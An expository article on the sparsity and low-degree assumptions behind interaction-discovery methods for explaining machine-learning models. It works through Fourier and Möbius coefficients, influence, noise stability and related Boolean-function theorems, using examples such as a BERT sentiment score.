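# Sparsity and low-degree assumptions in interaction discovery

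## Writing a model's output as a sum of interactions

Interaction discovery is the search for groups of inputs that jointly change the output of a machine-learning model. An analyst blanks out some of the inputs, such as words in a prompt or patches of an image, records the model's output, and repeats this for many different subsets. The same procedure works on internal parts of a neural network, which the analyst switches off, and on training examples, which the analyst leaves out before retraining the model. With n inputs there are 2^n possible groups, too many to test one by one once n passes twenty or thirty. Practical methods therefore assume that only a few groups matter (sparsity) and that those groups are small (low degree). These assumptions may not hold for a given model.

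### Why scores for single words mislead

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) tested a version of BERT, an early language model, that had been trained to judge film reviews. It gave the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" a sentiment score of +0.98. With "never" blanked out, the score fell to −0.96, so including "never" in this sentence raises the score by 1.94. "Never" and "fails" each lower the score on their own, but the two words together make a large positive contribution.

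Many popular explanation methods give each input one number. The best known is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages the change in the model's output when a word is added to different subsets of the other words. LIME, another common method, fits a weighted sum of single words to the model's outputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEX* that such methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails" in this sentence. Someone who relied on the positive score for "fails" would expect "Her acting fails to impress" to count as praise. The score correctly averages the word's effect, but the sign of that effect depends on the neighbouring word.

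A sum with terms for groups of words as well as single words can distinguish the two situations. On a conference poster from July 2025, Kang, Butler and colleagues printed such a sum for the same sentence, with −0.45 for "never", −0.61 for "fails" and +0.70 for the pair. The largest term, +0.97, is for the triple "never", "fails", "impress", so the pair does not account for the whole effect. They did not state which family of functions the terms multiply, and the number for a group depends on that family.

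### Features, masks and coefficients

A feature is a unit that the analyst can keep or mask, such as a word, a sentence, an image patch, an attention head (one of the parallel components in a layer of a language model) or a training example. A mask is a choice of which of the n features to keep. The analyst deletes the others or replaces them with a neutral value. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example sentence "The sequel truly elevated the original". A mask that keeps words 1, 2, 5 and 6 leaves "The sequel", two placeholders, and "the original".

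The value function f(S) is the model's output, as a single number, when only the features in the set S remain. For a classifier, a common choice is the raw score of the class that the model predicts for the intact input. A text generator has no class score, so Butler and colleagues use the perplexity of the answer it gave to the intact prompt. Perplexity rises as the model assigns that answer a lower probability. In both cases, f is defined for a single input, so each input has its own value function and its own interactions.

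We can think of f as a table with 2^n rows, one for each mask. A basis is a family of simple functions whose weighted sum can represent that table, and two bases are widely used here.

The first consists of parities. The parity function of a set T equals +1 on masks that keep an even number of the features in T and −1 on masks that keep an odd number. Its weight in f is the Fourier coefficient F(T), also known as the Walsh–Hadamard coefficient. The forward formula computes it from the outputs, and the inverse formula rebuilds the outputs from the coefficients:

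F(T) = 2^(−n) · Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · f(S), summing over all sets S

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T), summing over all sets T

The other basis consists of ANDs. The AND function of T equals 1 on masks that keep every feature in T and 0 on all other masks. Its weight is the Möbius coefficient I(T), also known as the Harsanyi dividend or Harsanyi interaction:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) · f(S), summing over the subsets S of T

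f(S) = Σ I(T), summing over the subsets T of S

For a pair of features, the Möbius formula is f({1,2}) − f({1}) − f({2}) + f(∅). This is how much the output changes from the fully masked input when both features are present, minus the changes when each is present alone. The formula uses only masks that hide everything outside the pair. The Fourier coefficient of the same pair averages over all 2^n masks, including those that leave most of the sentence in place.

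An interaction is the part of f that belongs to a set of features jointly and cannot be divided among the set's smaller subsets. Its degree, or order, is the number of features in the set. The degree of a function is the largest degree of any interaction with a non-zero coefficient, and it is the same in both bases.

Parities have a property that ANDs lack. If masks are uniform, meaning that each feature stays with probability one half, independently of the others, then the product of two different parities averages to zero. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, derives Parseval's identity from this. Squaring the Fourier sum and averaging over masks makes all the cross terms vanish, and what remains is

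average of f(S)² over all masks = Σ F(T)², summing over all sets T.

The Fourier coefficient of the empty set, F(∅), is the mean of f. By Parseval's identity, the variance of f is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients of the non-empty sets. The energy of a group of non-empty sets is the sum of their squared coefficients, so it measures how much of the variance comes from particular sets, or from all sets of a given size. The average degree of f is the average set size, weighted by energy.

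A surrogate is a short sum of interactions, written f̂, that an analyst fits to stand in for f. Its faithfulness, or R², is the share of the variance of f over masks that it reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ (f̂(S) − f(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)², where both sums run over all sets S and f̄ is the mean of f.

A value of 1 means a perfect copy. A surrogate that always returns the mean gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value.

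### Two features worked through

Suppose f equals 4 when the mask keeps both of two features and 0 otherwise. This is a simple example of an effect that needs two words at once.

The function has one non-zero coefficient in the Möbius basis, I({1,2}) = 4, but four in the Fourier basis: F(∅) = 1, F({1}) = −1, F({2}) = −1 and F({1,2}) = 1. On the mask that keeps both features, the two single-feature parities equal −1 and the pair's parity equals +1, so the Fourier terms add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. On the mask that keeps only the first feature, they add up to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.

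The mean of f² is 16/4 = 4, which equals the sum of the four squared coefficients, as Parseval's identity requires. The mean of f is 1, so the variance is 4 − 1 = 3. The single-feature terms account for 2 of this variance and the pair term for 1.

In the appendix to *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues use Parseval's identity to prove which surrogate is best among those restricted to sets of at most d features. By the identity, the squared error of any surrogate, averaged over uniform masks, equals the sum of squared differences between its Fourier coefficients and those of f. The best restricted surrogate therefore keeps f's coefficients on the sets it is allowed to use, and its R² is the share of the energy that those sets hold. In this example, the best sum without the pair has an R² of 2/3.

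| Features kept | f | Best linear fit | Error (f minus fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | +1 |

Single-feature terms can explain two-thirds of the variance in a function that consists only of a joint effect. When a linear surrogate reaches a respectable R², its single-feature terms may therefore be approximating an AND.

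Other ways of discarding the pair do worse. Each feature's Shapley value is 2, half of the joint effect, and adding these values to a baseline of 0 predicts 0, 2, 2 and 4 on the four masks, for an R² of 1/3. Dropping the pair's Möbius coefficient leaves a surrogate that always returns 0, which has an R² of −1/3. Under uniform masks, dropping the coefficients of large sets is guaranteed to give the best low-degree approximation in the Fourier basis, but not in the AND basis.

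The definition of R² also differs between papers. The formula in *Learning to Understand* divides by the sum of f(S)² without first subtracting the mean of f, so it agrees with the usual R² only when f averages to zero over masks. Kang and colleagues write that they generally ensure this. In this example f is not centred, so their formula would give the linear fit a score of 3/4, while the usual R² is 2/3.

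### The two assumptions, exactly

Exact sparsity requires that at most K coefficients are non-zero, where K is much smaller than 2^n, but the analyst does not know in advance which ones they are. Approximate sparsity allows every coefficient to be non-zero and requires only that some K of them reproduce f to a stated accuracy, such as an R² of 0.9. In the Fourier basis with uniform masks, the best choice is the K coefficients largest in magnitude, and the mean squared error is the sum of the squares of the rest.

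Low degree has a hard and a soft form too. In the hard form, the coefficient of every set with more than d features is exactly zero. In the soft form, those sets together hold at most a small share of the variance. A trained network rarely produces coefficients that are exactly zero, so the approximate forms are the relevant ones for real models. A claim that a model "is sparse" therefore means little without a stated K and accuracy.

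Kang and colleagues proved their 2024 results for exact forms of the sparsity and low-degree assumptions in the Möbius basis. Under the first, the K sets with non-zero coefficients are drawn uniformly at random from all 2^n subsets of the features; under the second, they are drawn uniformly from the subsets with at most t features. With 100 features, a random subset has about 50 members, so this form of sparsity alone describes a model in which most interactions involve about 50 features. If subsets are limited to t = 5, about 95 per cent of the eligible ones have exactly five members, and single features hardly appear. The independent draws are meant to measure the fundamental difficulty of recovery, and Kang and colleagues note that an algorithm could exploit any correlation between the positions of the non-zero coefficients. One such correlation is hierarchy, in which a large interaction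 on a set comes with large interactions on its subsets.

Sparsity and low degree are easy to confuse because a simple function often has both. Four functions of n = 100 features show the difference.

| Function | Non-zero Fourier terms, leaving out the mean | Degree | Do a few terms suffice? | Do small sets suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three of the features | 4 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
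| Sum of all 100 features with equal weights | 100, all of one size | 1 | No: ten terms give R² = 0.1 | Yes |
| Parity of all 100 features | 1 | 100 | Yes | No |
| An independent random number for each mask | About 2^100, of similar size | 100 | No | No |

The majority vote is an example from O'Donnell. With each feature and the outcome coded as +1 or −1, the vote equals half the sum of the three features minus half their product. Each of the four coefficients squares to 1/4, so the single features account for 3/4 of the energy and the triple for 1/4. The lecture notes mistakenly give one half for each. The other 97 features have no effect.

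In the equal-weight sum, all hundred features contribute equally. Each term that a surrogate omits accounts for one hundredth of the variance, so an R² of 0.9 requires ninety terms. A hundred terms is still a tiny fraction of the 2^100 possible terms, and in that loose sense a hard degree limit always implies sparsity when the limit is small and n is large. But the degree limit only bounds the number of terms. The list can still be too long to read or to find with few model calls, and for a fixed limit of K terms, low degree does not imply sparsity.

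The parity of all 100 features is the opposite case, sparse but not low-degree. A single coefficient describes it exactly, but any surrogate built only from sets of 99 or fewer features has an R² of at most 0. Masking any one feature flips the output, regardless of which others are masked.

A random function of 100 inputs is neither sparse nor low-degree. Its Fourier coefficients are random numbers of similar size, and if the outputs follow a normal distribution, capturing 90 per cent of the energy takes more than two fifths of all 2^100 coefficients. The energy on sets of a given size is proportional to the number of such sets, so the average degree is 50.

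### What the assumptions save

One hundred features form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples, 3,921,225 sets of four and 75,287,520 sets of five. Including the single features, that makes about 79 million sets of at most five features. There are 2^100 sets of any size, or roughly 1.3 × 10^30. For an arbitrary function, any method must query the model on every mask to find the coefficients, because each output affects them and the output on an untested mask could be anything.

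A hard degree limit of five thus shrinks the problem by a factor of more than 10^22, but the remaining list still takes very long to work through when each model call takes seconds. Sparsity is needed to reduce the number of calls further. Kang and colleagues showed that if K Möbius coefficients are non-zero and their positions are random, a number of model calls proportional to K·n is enough to recover all of them. When no interaction has more than t features, the number falls to the order of K·t·log n. For K = 1,000, t = 5 and n = 100, this means 100,000 and about 33,000 calls, ignoring constant factors. Both results are asymptotic. They hold with probability approaching one as n grows, and they limit how fast K and t may grow with n. Sparsity also makes the explanation easier to understand, because readers have far fewer than 79 million numbers to look at.

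### Origins

The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, where players take the place of features and a coalition's payoff takes the place of the model's output. The Möbius coefficients carry the name of the economist John Harsanyi because they are the dividends in the theory of n-player bargaining from his 1958 doctoral thesis. A coalition's dividend is its payoff minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. The Shapley value, which is a few years older, divides each dividend equally among the coalition's members, so in the two-feature example it split a joint effect of 4 into two scores of 2.

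Statisticians face the same counting problem in factorial experiments. If each of n factors has a high and a low setting, testing every combination takes 2^n runs. Statisticians often run only a fraction of these, using the working assumption that a few effects account for most of the variation, which is called effect sparsity. They also give priority to single factors and low-order interactions. Masking is a factorial experiment in which the two settings are "keep" and "remove".

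Researchers explaining machine-learning models first extended the Shapley value to sets of features by fixing a maximum set size, or order, and scoring every set up to that size. The Shapley–Taylor index of 2020 gives each set below the maximum order its Möbius coefficient and distributes the coefficients of larger sets among the sets of maximum order. The Faith-Banzhaf index of 2023 uses the best fit of limited degree under uniform masks, which is the truncated Fourier sum in another notation. These indices limit the degree but do not use sparsity, so the computation grows roughly as n^d for n features and maximum order d. Kang and colleagues report in *SPEX* that earlier methods handled about 20 features.

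A group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, combined the two assumptions for this purpose. *Learning to Understand* stated them for Möbius coefficients in 2024. A year later, *SPEX* restated them for Fourier coefficients and used them to search for interactions among up to about 1,000 features. *ProxySPEX* added an assumption of hierarchy to reduce the number of model calls. *SPEX* calls f sparse if F(T) is close to zero for most sets T, and low degree if the large coefficients belong to small sets. Neither definition sets a threshold. Kang and colleagues present sparsity and low degree as regularities that earlier work and their own experiments found in deep-learning models. They list the dependence on sparsity as a limitation because their algorithm can fail on a model that isn't sparse.

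## When low-order terms carry most of the output

A function of 100 features has 2^100 coefficients, so an analyst cannot compute them all to see whether the large ones belong to small sets of features. Boolean function analysis offers an indirect way to check. For uniform masks and the Fourier basis, most of the energy must lie on small sets if switching one feature between kept and masked changes the output little compared with how much the output varies overall.

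### Influence and average degree

The influence of a feature i measures how much the output depends on whether the mask keeps i. O'Donnell defines it for real-valued functions as

Inf(i) = average over all masks S of [(f(S with i) − f(S without i)) / 2]²

If f has yes/no outputs, coded as +1 and −1, the influence of feature i is the probability that flipping it changes the output. The geneticist Penrose introduced influence in 1946 to measure voting power. The lawyer Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965 and sued a county board in New York State whose voting system gave some towns an influence of zero.

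To derive the Fourier formula for influence, write f as a sum of parities and flip feature i. The parity of a set without i stays the same and cancels from the difference. The parity of a set T that contains i changes sign, so after halving it contributes its coefficient F(T), up to sign, times the parity of the other members of T. These remaining parities are all different, and Parseval's identity gives

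Inf(i) = Σ F(T)², summing over all sets T that contain i.

The influence of a feature is therefore the energy of all the sets it belongs to. When we add up the influences of all n features, a set with three members enters the sum three times, once for each member:

Inf(1) + … + Inf(n) = Σ |T| · F(T)², summing over all sets T.

This sum is the total influence. Dividing it by the variance gives the average degree. In the earlier two-feature example, f equals 4 if the mask keeps both features and 0 otherwise. Flipping feature 1 changes the output by 4 if the mask keeps feature 2 and by 0 if it does not. Its influence is the average of the squares of half these changes, 2² and 0², which is 2. Feature 2 has the same influence, so the total is 4. The variance is 3, so the average degree is 4/3.

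The average degree limits how much energy large sets can hold. If sets of size k or more hold a share p of the energy, they contribute at least k·p to the average degree, so p is at most the average degree divided by k. With an average degree of 1.5, sets of five or more features hold at most 1.5/5 = 30 per cent of the energy, so the best surrogate built from sets of up to four features has an R² of at least 0.7.

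We can tighten this by counting the rest of the energy too. It lies on sets with at least one member, so it contributes at least 1 − p, and the bound becomes

p ≤ (average degree − 1) / (k − 1).

For an average degree of 1.5 and k = 5, the bound is 12.5 per cent. A function with 87.5 per cent of its energy on single features and 12.5 per cent on sets of five has an average degree of 1.5, so the average degree alone cannot give a better bound.

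The average degree is the total influence divided by the variance, so it can be high even when the total influence is tiny. The AND of 20 features, coded as +1 and −1, has a total influence of about 0.00004, because flipping a feature almost never changes the answer. But the answer is almost always "no", so the variance is ten times smaller still, and the average degree is 10. The same happens with any rare output. O'Donnell states an inequality which implies that a yes/no function with "yes" on a fraction α of masks has an average degree of at least ½·log₂(1/α). If a classifier gives "yes" on one mask in 1,024, its average degree is at least 5, whatever its internal structure.

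### Estimating the average degree from pairs of masks

The average degree is cheap to estimate. The analyst draws a uniform mask, picks one of the n features at random, and runs the model twice, once on the mask and once with that feature flipped. By the definition of influence, the squared difference between the two outputs averages 4/n times the total influence. For two independent masks, the squared difference averages twice the variance. The ratio gives

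average degree = (n/2) × (mean squared difference after one flip) / (mean squared difference between independent masks).

This procedure doesn't fit a surrogate or assume sparsity or low degree, so an analyst can use it to check a surrogate that relies on those assumptions. Suppose a yes/no function of 100 features gives "yes" on half of the masks and has an average degree of 1.5. A single flip then changes the answer with probability 1.5 per cent. Ten thousand pairs yield about 150 changes, give or take 12, so the estimate is 1.5 ± 0.12. For a real-valued output, the error also depends on how evenly the differences are spread. If a few rare flips cause very large changes, a sample can miss them and the estimate will be too low. The procedure does not reveal which features interact.

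Statisticians call the average degree the mean dimension and also define it for inputs with more than two values. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) reports estimates for the ten outputs of a neural-network classifier, before the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities. The estimates range from 1.35 to 1.92 across thirteen ways of sampling the inputs. Even at 1.92, groups of five or more inputs account for at most 23 per cent of the variance. The experiments varied the input values instead of masking features, so these figures do not apply directly to masking.

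A function can have a high average degree even when small sets hold most of its energy. A majority vote of n features has an average degree of about 0.8·√n, which is 8 for 101 features and 80 for 10,001. As n grows, the share of energy on each set size approaches a fixed limit, with about 64 per cent on single features, 11 per cent on triples and 5 per cent on sets of five. Sets of up to about 25 features hold 90 per cent. The rest is spread thinly over much larger sets, which raise the average. For 101 features, the bound from the average degree limits the share on sets of more than 25 only to 28 per cent, and for 10,001 features it gives no limit at all.

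### Noise stability

Flipping many features at once gives a bound that holds for majority votes of any size. Suppose S is a uniformly random mask. A second mask, S′, copies each feature's state from S with probability ρ and otherwise keeps or masks the feature according to a fresh coin toss. The masks are identical at ρ = 1 and independent at ρ = 0. The noise stability of f at ρ is the average of f(S)·f(S′).

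To see how it depends on degree, consider a single parity function of a set T. Its product over the two masks splits into one factor per member of T, and each factor equals +1 if S and S′ agree on that feature and −1 if they do not. The factor averages ρ, since a feature left alone always agrees and a fresh coin toss averages zero. The features are independent, so the whole product averages ρ^|T|. Products of two different parities average zero, as they do for a single mask. Therefore

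Stab(ρ) = Σ ρ^|T| · F(T)², summing over all sets T.

At ρ = 0.9, the stability sum retains 90 per cent of the energy on a single feature and 12 per cent of the energy on a set of twenty. For the two-feature function that equals 4 or 0, the stability is 1 + 2ρ + ρ², where the coefficients are the squared mean (1), the energy on single features (2) and the energy on the pair (1).

An analyst can estimate the correlation between the two outputs by running the model on many such pairs. This correlation is c(ρ) = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …, where w_k is the share of the energy on sets of size k. The slope of c is w₁ at ρ = 0 and the average degree at ρ = 1. Each value of ρ gives one linear equation in the unknown shares, so the analyst can estimate them by measuring c(ρ) at several values of ρ.

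Sampling error limits how much detail this method can recover. At ρ = 0.5, sets of ten features contribute 0.1 per cent of their energy to the correlation, and sets of eleven contribute 0.05 per cent. At values of ρ near 1, large sets do contribute, but sets of neighbouring sizes contribute almost the same fraction of their energy. The method can therefore separate single features, pairs and triples from each other and from larger sets, but not sets of 17 from sets of 18.

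A single value of ρ is enough for a bound on the share p held by sets of size k or more. Those sets contribute at most p·ρ^k to the correlation and all others at most (1 − p)·ρ, so

p ≤ (ρ − c(ρ)) / (ρ − ρ^k).

For a large majority vote at ρ = 0.95, the correlation is 0.80, and the upper bound on the share from sets of more than 25 features is 22 per cent. The true share is 10 per cent. The bound stays near 22 per cent for 10,001 features, where the average degree gives no information.

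*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) prefers noise stability to average sensitivity (the name for total influence when outputs are yes/no), partly because average sensitivity does not extend readily to real-valued domains. That objection applies to continuous inputs, where "flipping" a feature has no obvious meaning. In interaction discovery the inputs are binary masks, so both quantities are well defined even when the model's output is a real number.

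### Functions that are provably low degree

Mathematicians have proved from structure alone that some classes of functions have low degree. The bounds below assume uniform masks. O(·) hides a constant factor, and ε is the energy allowed on larger sets.

| Function | Set size beyond which at most ε of the energy lies | Outputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree of depth d | d, with ε = 0 | Any real numbers |
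| Decision tree with s leaves | log₂(s/ε) | Yes/no |
| AND/OR circuit with d layers and s gates | O(log(s/ε))^(d−1) · log(1/ε) | Yes/no |
| Weighted vote with a threshold | O(1/ε²) | Yes/no |
| Sign of a polynomial of degree d | O(1/ε^(4d+6)) | Yes/no |

For yes/no outputs coded as +1 and −1, the squared coefficients, including the empty set's, add up to 1, and ε is a part of that total. It is close to a share of the variance only if both answers are common. The AND of 20 features has almost no variance, so its energy on large sets is almost zero in absolute terms.

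A decision tree checks one feature at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. In a tree of depth d, each leaf depends on at most d features, and the tree is a sum over its leaves, so its degree is at most d. A tree with s leaves can be much deeper than log₂(s/ε), but a uniform mask reaches any given leaf below that depth with probability less than ε/s, so cutting the tree off at that depth and returning 0 changes the output on at most a fraction ε of masks. For 1,000 leaves and ε = 0.1, the cut-off depth is about 13. The same argument works for real-valued leaves if the outputs are bounded, and the mean squared error is then at most ε times the square of the largest output magnitude.

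A hard degree limit is much more restrictive for yes/no functions than for real-valued ones. O'Donnell proves that a yes/no function of degree k depends on at most k·2^(k−1) features, which is 12 for degree 3. Real-valued functions have no such limit. For example, an equal-weight sum of 100 features has degree 1 but depends on all 100.

*Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability* (Linial, Mansour and Nisan, 1993) studies circuits made of a few alternating layers of AND and OR gates, where a gate can read any number of inputs. It proves that if such a circuit has few gates, almost all its Fourier energy is on small sets of input variables. The bound on set size grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of gates, and each extra layer raises that power by one.

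The proof fixes most of the features at random and examines the function of the features that remain. By Håstad's switching lemma, an AND of small ORs then almost always collapses into a shallow decision tree. A shallow tree can be written as an OR of small ANDs, so the second layer of gates merges with the third, and the circuit loses a layer. After enough rounds, the whole circuit is a shallow tree. If the original function had much energy on very large sets, those sets would still have many unfixed members, and the tree would have a high degree, which is impossible for a shallow tree.

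Low sensitivity also makes these circuits easy to tell apart from random functions. O'Donnell describes a test that uses one pair of queries differing in a single random feature. A random function gives different answers to the two queries half the time, while a small circuit of fixed depth does so with probability of only about (log n)^k / n, for some constant k.

The constants in the general theorem are too large for interaction discovery. For a two-layer circuit whose first-layer gates each read at most five features, the constants in O'Donnell's proof guarantee that 90 per cent of the energy lies on sets of up to 886 features, which is trivially true for a prompt with 100. If the circuit is an AND of ORs, a separate argument by Amano shows that its total influence is at most 5. If its "yes" and "no" outputs are also equally common, sets of 41 or more features then hold at most 10 per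 cent of the energy.

The circuit theorem doesn't cover a majority vote of many features, because a circuit of fixed depth needs a huge number of gates to compute one. This matters for neural networks, whose basic unit, in its simplest form, outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* (Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm, 2001) showed that such weighted votes resist noise. If each feature flips with probability δ, the outcome changes with probability at most a constant times δ^(1/4), regardless of the number of features or their weights. *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority* (Peres) improved this bound to 2·√δ, which is the best possible apart from the constant.

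His proof sets δ = 1/m and divides the features at random into m groups, so that flipping one whole group has the same effect as the noise. The flip changes the outcome only if that group's subtotal outweighs everything else, in which case the group was on the winning side before the flip. Otherwise, the group is on the winning side half the time. So the probability of a change is twice the amount by which the group's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. The signs of the m subtotals behave like independent coin tosses, and the larger side of m coin tosses exceeds m/2 by at most √m/2 on average. The excess per group is therefore at most 1/(2·√m), and the probability of a change is at most about 1/√m, or √δ. Ties and rounding account for the larger constant in the theorem.

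O'Donnell's version of the noise bound implies that, in any weighted vote, sets of k or more features hold at most about 4.6/√k of the energy. This bound falls below 10 per cent only when k exceeds 2,100, whereas the equal-weight majority's actual share falls below 10 per cent at a k of about 25. Researchers had conjectured that the equal-weight majority is the least stable weighted vote, which would have made it a convenient worst case. Jain (2017), in *A Counterexample to the "Majority is Least Stable" Conjecture*, disproved this with five features weighted 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, a vote that has 68.75 per cent of its energy on single features, against 70.3 per cent for the equal-weight majority of five. The gap is small, and O'Donnell suggests that the limiting stability of large majorities may still be a valid lower bound for all weighted votes.

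### From a model's decision to its logit

Interaction methods usually explain a classifier's raw score, or logit, but the yes/no theorems apply only to the decision taken from it. The two can have very different degrees. A logit that adds up its features has degree 1, but its sign is a majority vote, with about 36 per cent of its energy on sets of more than one feature. In *Bounding the Sensitivity of Polynomial Threshold Functions*, Harsha, Klivans and Meka (2014) bounded the energy on large sets when the logit is a polynomial of degree d, by showing that flipping each feature with probability δ changes the sign with probability at most of order δ^(1/(4d+6)). For d = 2 the exponent is 1/14, so halving the bound on that energy requires sets 16,384 times larger. Kane later proved a bound close to √δ for every fixed degree.

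A low-degree decision does not guarantee a low-degree logit. For example, a logit might be positive whenever the mask keeps the word "good" and negative otherwise, while its magnitude varies irregularly with all the other words. The decision then has degree 1, but the logit can have energy on sets of every size. The formulas for influence, average degree and noise stability also hold for logits, as does the degree bound for trees of limited depth, but the results for small circuits and weighted votes do not.

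Combining weighted votes can also destroy the guarantee. An exercise in O'Donnell shows that any yes/no function that depends only on how many features the mask keeps is a sum of at most 2n weighted votes, plus a constant. The parity of 100 features is such a function, so a network with one hidden layer of 200 threshold units can compute it exactly. Peres's bound holds for each unit, but their low-order terms cancel in the sum, leaving all of the energy on the single set of 100 features. A network built from low-degree units can therefore have the highest degree possible, and whether a trained network is low degree depends on its learned weights.

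## When a small number of terms is enough

A low-degree function can still need a very large number of terms. If a function of 100 features has equal energy on every set of up to five features, a surrogate needs about 71 million of the 79 million terms to reach an R² of 0.9. There are roughly n^d/d! sets of size d among n features, and a degree limit does not restrict how the energy divides among them. Far fewer terms are enough if the outputs are yes/no, if the absolute values of the coefficients have a small sum, or if the outputs stay within a fixed range.

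### Yes/no functions of a fixed degree

The earlier limit of d·2^(d−1) features for a yes/no function of degree d is a 1994 theorem of Nisan and Szegedy. *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables* (Wellens, 2019) summarises their proof, which bounds influence from above and below. With outputs coded as +1 and −1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, and no set with a non-zero coefficient has more than d members, so the total influence, Σ |T|·F(T)², is at most d.

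The lower bound applies to any feature i that f depends on. Half the difference between f with feature i and f without it is a function of the remaining features with values −1, 0 and +1. Its degree is at most d − 1, and it is not zero everywhere. Any function of degree k that is not zero everywhere is non-zero on at least one mask in 2^k. However we fix the features outside one of the largest sets with a non-zero coefficient, that set's coefficient stays the same, because no larger set has a non-zero coefficient. At least one of the 2^k settings of the features in the set therefore gives a non-zero value. It follows that flipping feature i changes f on at least one mask in 2^(d−1), so every relevant feature has an influence of at least 1/2^(d−1). If the influences add up to at most d, there can be no more than d·2^(d−1) relevant features.

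Later work removed the factor d. *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables* (Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks, 2018) lowered the limit to 6.614·2^d, and Wellens's method lowered it to 4.394·2^d, according to *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables* (Valyuzhenich, 2026). These improvements change little for interaction discovery, because 4.394·2^d is smaller than the 1994 limit only from degree 9 upwards. At degree 5, the 1994 limit of 80 features is still lower. Chiarelli and colleagues also constructed functions with 3·2^(d−1) − 2 relevant features, or 46 at degree 5, so the limit cannot fall much further. Valyuzhenich's theorem covers features with more than two states, such as a word that the analyst can keep, delete or replace. With three states, a yes/no function of degree d depends on at most 2.854·3^d features.

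The number of non-zero terms is also limited, because the non-zero coefficients of a yes/no function cannot be arbitrarily small. We can write f as 1 − 2g, where g has outputs 0 and 1. The Möbius coefficients of g are sums and differences of zeros and ones, so they are whole numbers. The AND of a set T is an average of 2^|T| parities with plus or minus signs, so each parity has weight ±1/2^|T|. Since no set in this expansion has more than d members, every Fourier coefficient of g is a multiple of 1/2^d, and every Fourier coefficient of f is a multiple of 1/2^(d−1). Each non-zero coefficient of f therefore has a square of at least 1/4^(d−1). The squares add up to 1, so at most 4^(d−1) coefficients are non-zero.

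This limit is 16 terms for degree 3 and 256 for degree 5, whether the prompt has 100 words or 10,000. Some functions reach it. One example is a decision tree of depth 3 that checks a different feature at each of its seven nodes and returns +1 or −1 according to the last feature it checks. It has exactly 16 non-zero coefficients, each +1/4 or −1/4.

The argument requires an exact degree limit, which a tiny change to the function can break. If we take a yes/no function of degree 3 on 100 features and change its answer on one mask out of 2^100, its degree rises to 100. Nobody could notice such a change by running the model, so a useful theorem has to hold despite it.

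### Low total influence

Friedgut proved an approximate version in 1998. If a yes/no function has total influence at most M, some function of at most 2^(C·M/ε) features, where C is a constant, agrees with it on all but a fraction ε of masks. This bound does not depend on the total number of features in the input. *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF's* (Keller and Lifshitz, 2017) describes the theorem as having a wide variety of applications.

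The proof keeps the features whose influence is above a threshold τ. There are at most M/τ of them, because the influences add up to at most M. It then discards the terms for sets with more than k = 2M/ε members and the terms for smaller sets that contain a feature with influence below τ. The larger sets hold at most ε/2 of the energy, by the averaging argument used earlier for the average degree. For the smaller sets, the proof uses an inequality of Bonami and Beckner, which implies that a function with values −1, 0 and +1 has little of its energy on small sets if it is rarely non-zero. If it is non-zero on a fraction τ of masks, sets of up to k members hold at most a share 3^k·√τ of its energy. Applied to the half-difference for each discarded feature, this bounds the lost energy by 3^k·√τ·M, which is below ε/2 if τ is small enough. The remaining terms form a sum over small sets of the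 kept features, and the sign of this sum is the approximating yes/no function.

The threshold has to be extremely small. For a total influence of 1.5 and ε = 0.1, these steps allow more than 10^31 features, so they give no information about a prompt of a hundred words. Even with better constants, the theorem would still be limited. Kelman, Kindler and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?* that it becomes useless when the total influence grows faster than log n, since 2^(C·M/ε) then exceeds n.

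The sensitivity of a mask is the number of single-feature flips that change the output there, and its average over masks is the total influence. *Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler* (Eldan, Kindler and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the condition by showing that it is enough to bound the average of the sensitivity raised to a power p, for some p above one half. Low powers give less weight to a few very sensitive masks. But p cannot go down to one half, because the average square root of the sensitivity of a majority vote stays near 1.1 for any number of voters, yet no small group of voters approximates the outcome.

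None of this holds for real-valued outputs. The equal-weight sum has a total influence of only 1 when its variance is scaled to 1, yet no short list of terms reproduces it.

### The sum of the absolute coefficients

A different condition works for any real-valued function and needs no degree limit. Let L be the sum of |F(T)| over all sets T. Choose an error ε and discard every coefficient smaller in magnitude than ε/L.

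- Energy lost: Σ F(T)² ≤ (ε/L) · Σ |F(T)| ≤ ε, summing over the discarded sets.
- Each coefficient that remains has a magnitude of at least ε/L, and together their magnitudes add up to at most L.
- So at most L / (ε/L) = L²/ε coefficients remain.

Decision trees are the standard application. A tree is a sum over its leaves, and each leaf contributes its output times a function that equals 1 on the masks that reach the leaf and 0 elsewhere. If the path to the leaf checks k features, this function is a sum of 2^k parities with coefficients of 1/2^k or −1/2^k, whose absolute values add up to 1. For outputs of magnitude at most 1, L is therefore at most the number of leaves. A tree with 20 leaves needs at most 4,000 terms for ε = 0.1, even if it is a long chain that checks 19 features along one branch. For a tree with 1,000 leaves, the limit rises to ten million terms.

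As in the earlier yes/no theorems, ε is an absolute amount of energy, not a share of the variance. For the AND of 20 features, coded as +1 and −1, L is just under 3, so the bound gives at most 90 terms for ε = 0.1. But the total variance is only about 0.000004, so a constant equal to the more common output (−1 or +1) already meets the target without any interactions. To explain 90 per cent of the variance, a surrogate needs about 944,000 terms, because the coefficients of all 1,048,575 non-empty sets have the same magnitude.

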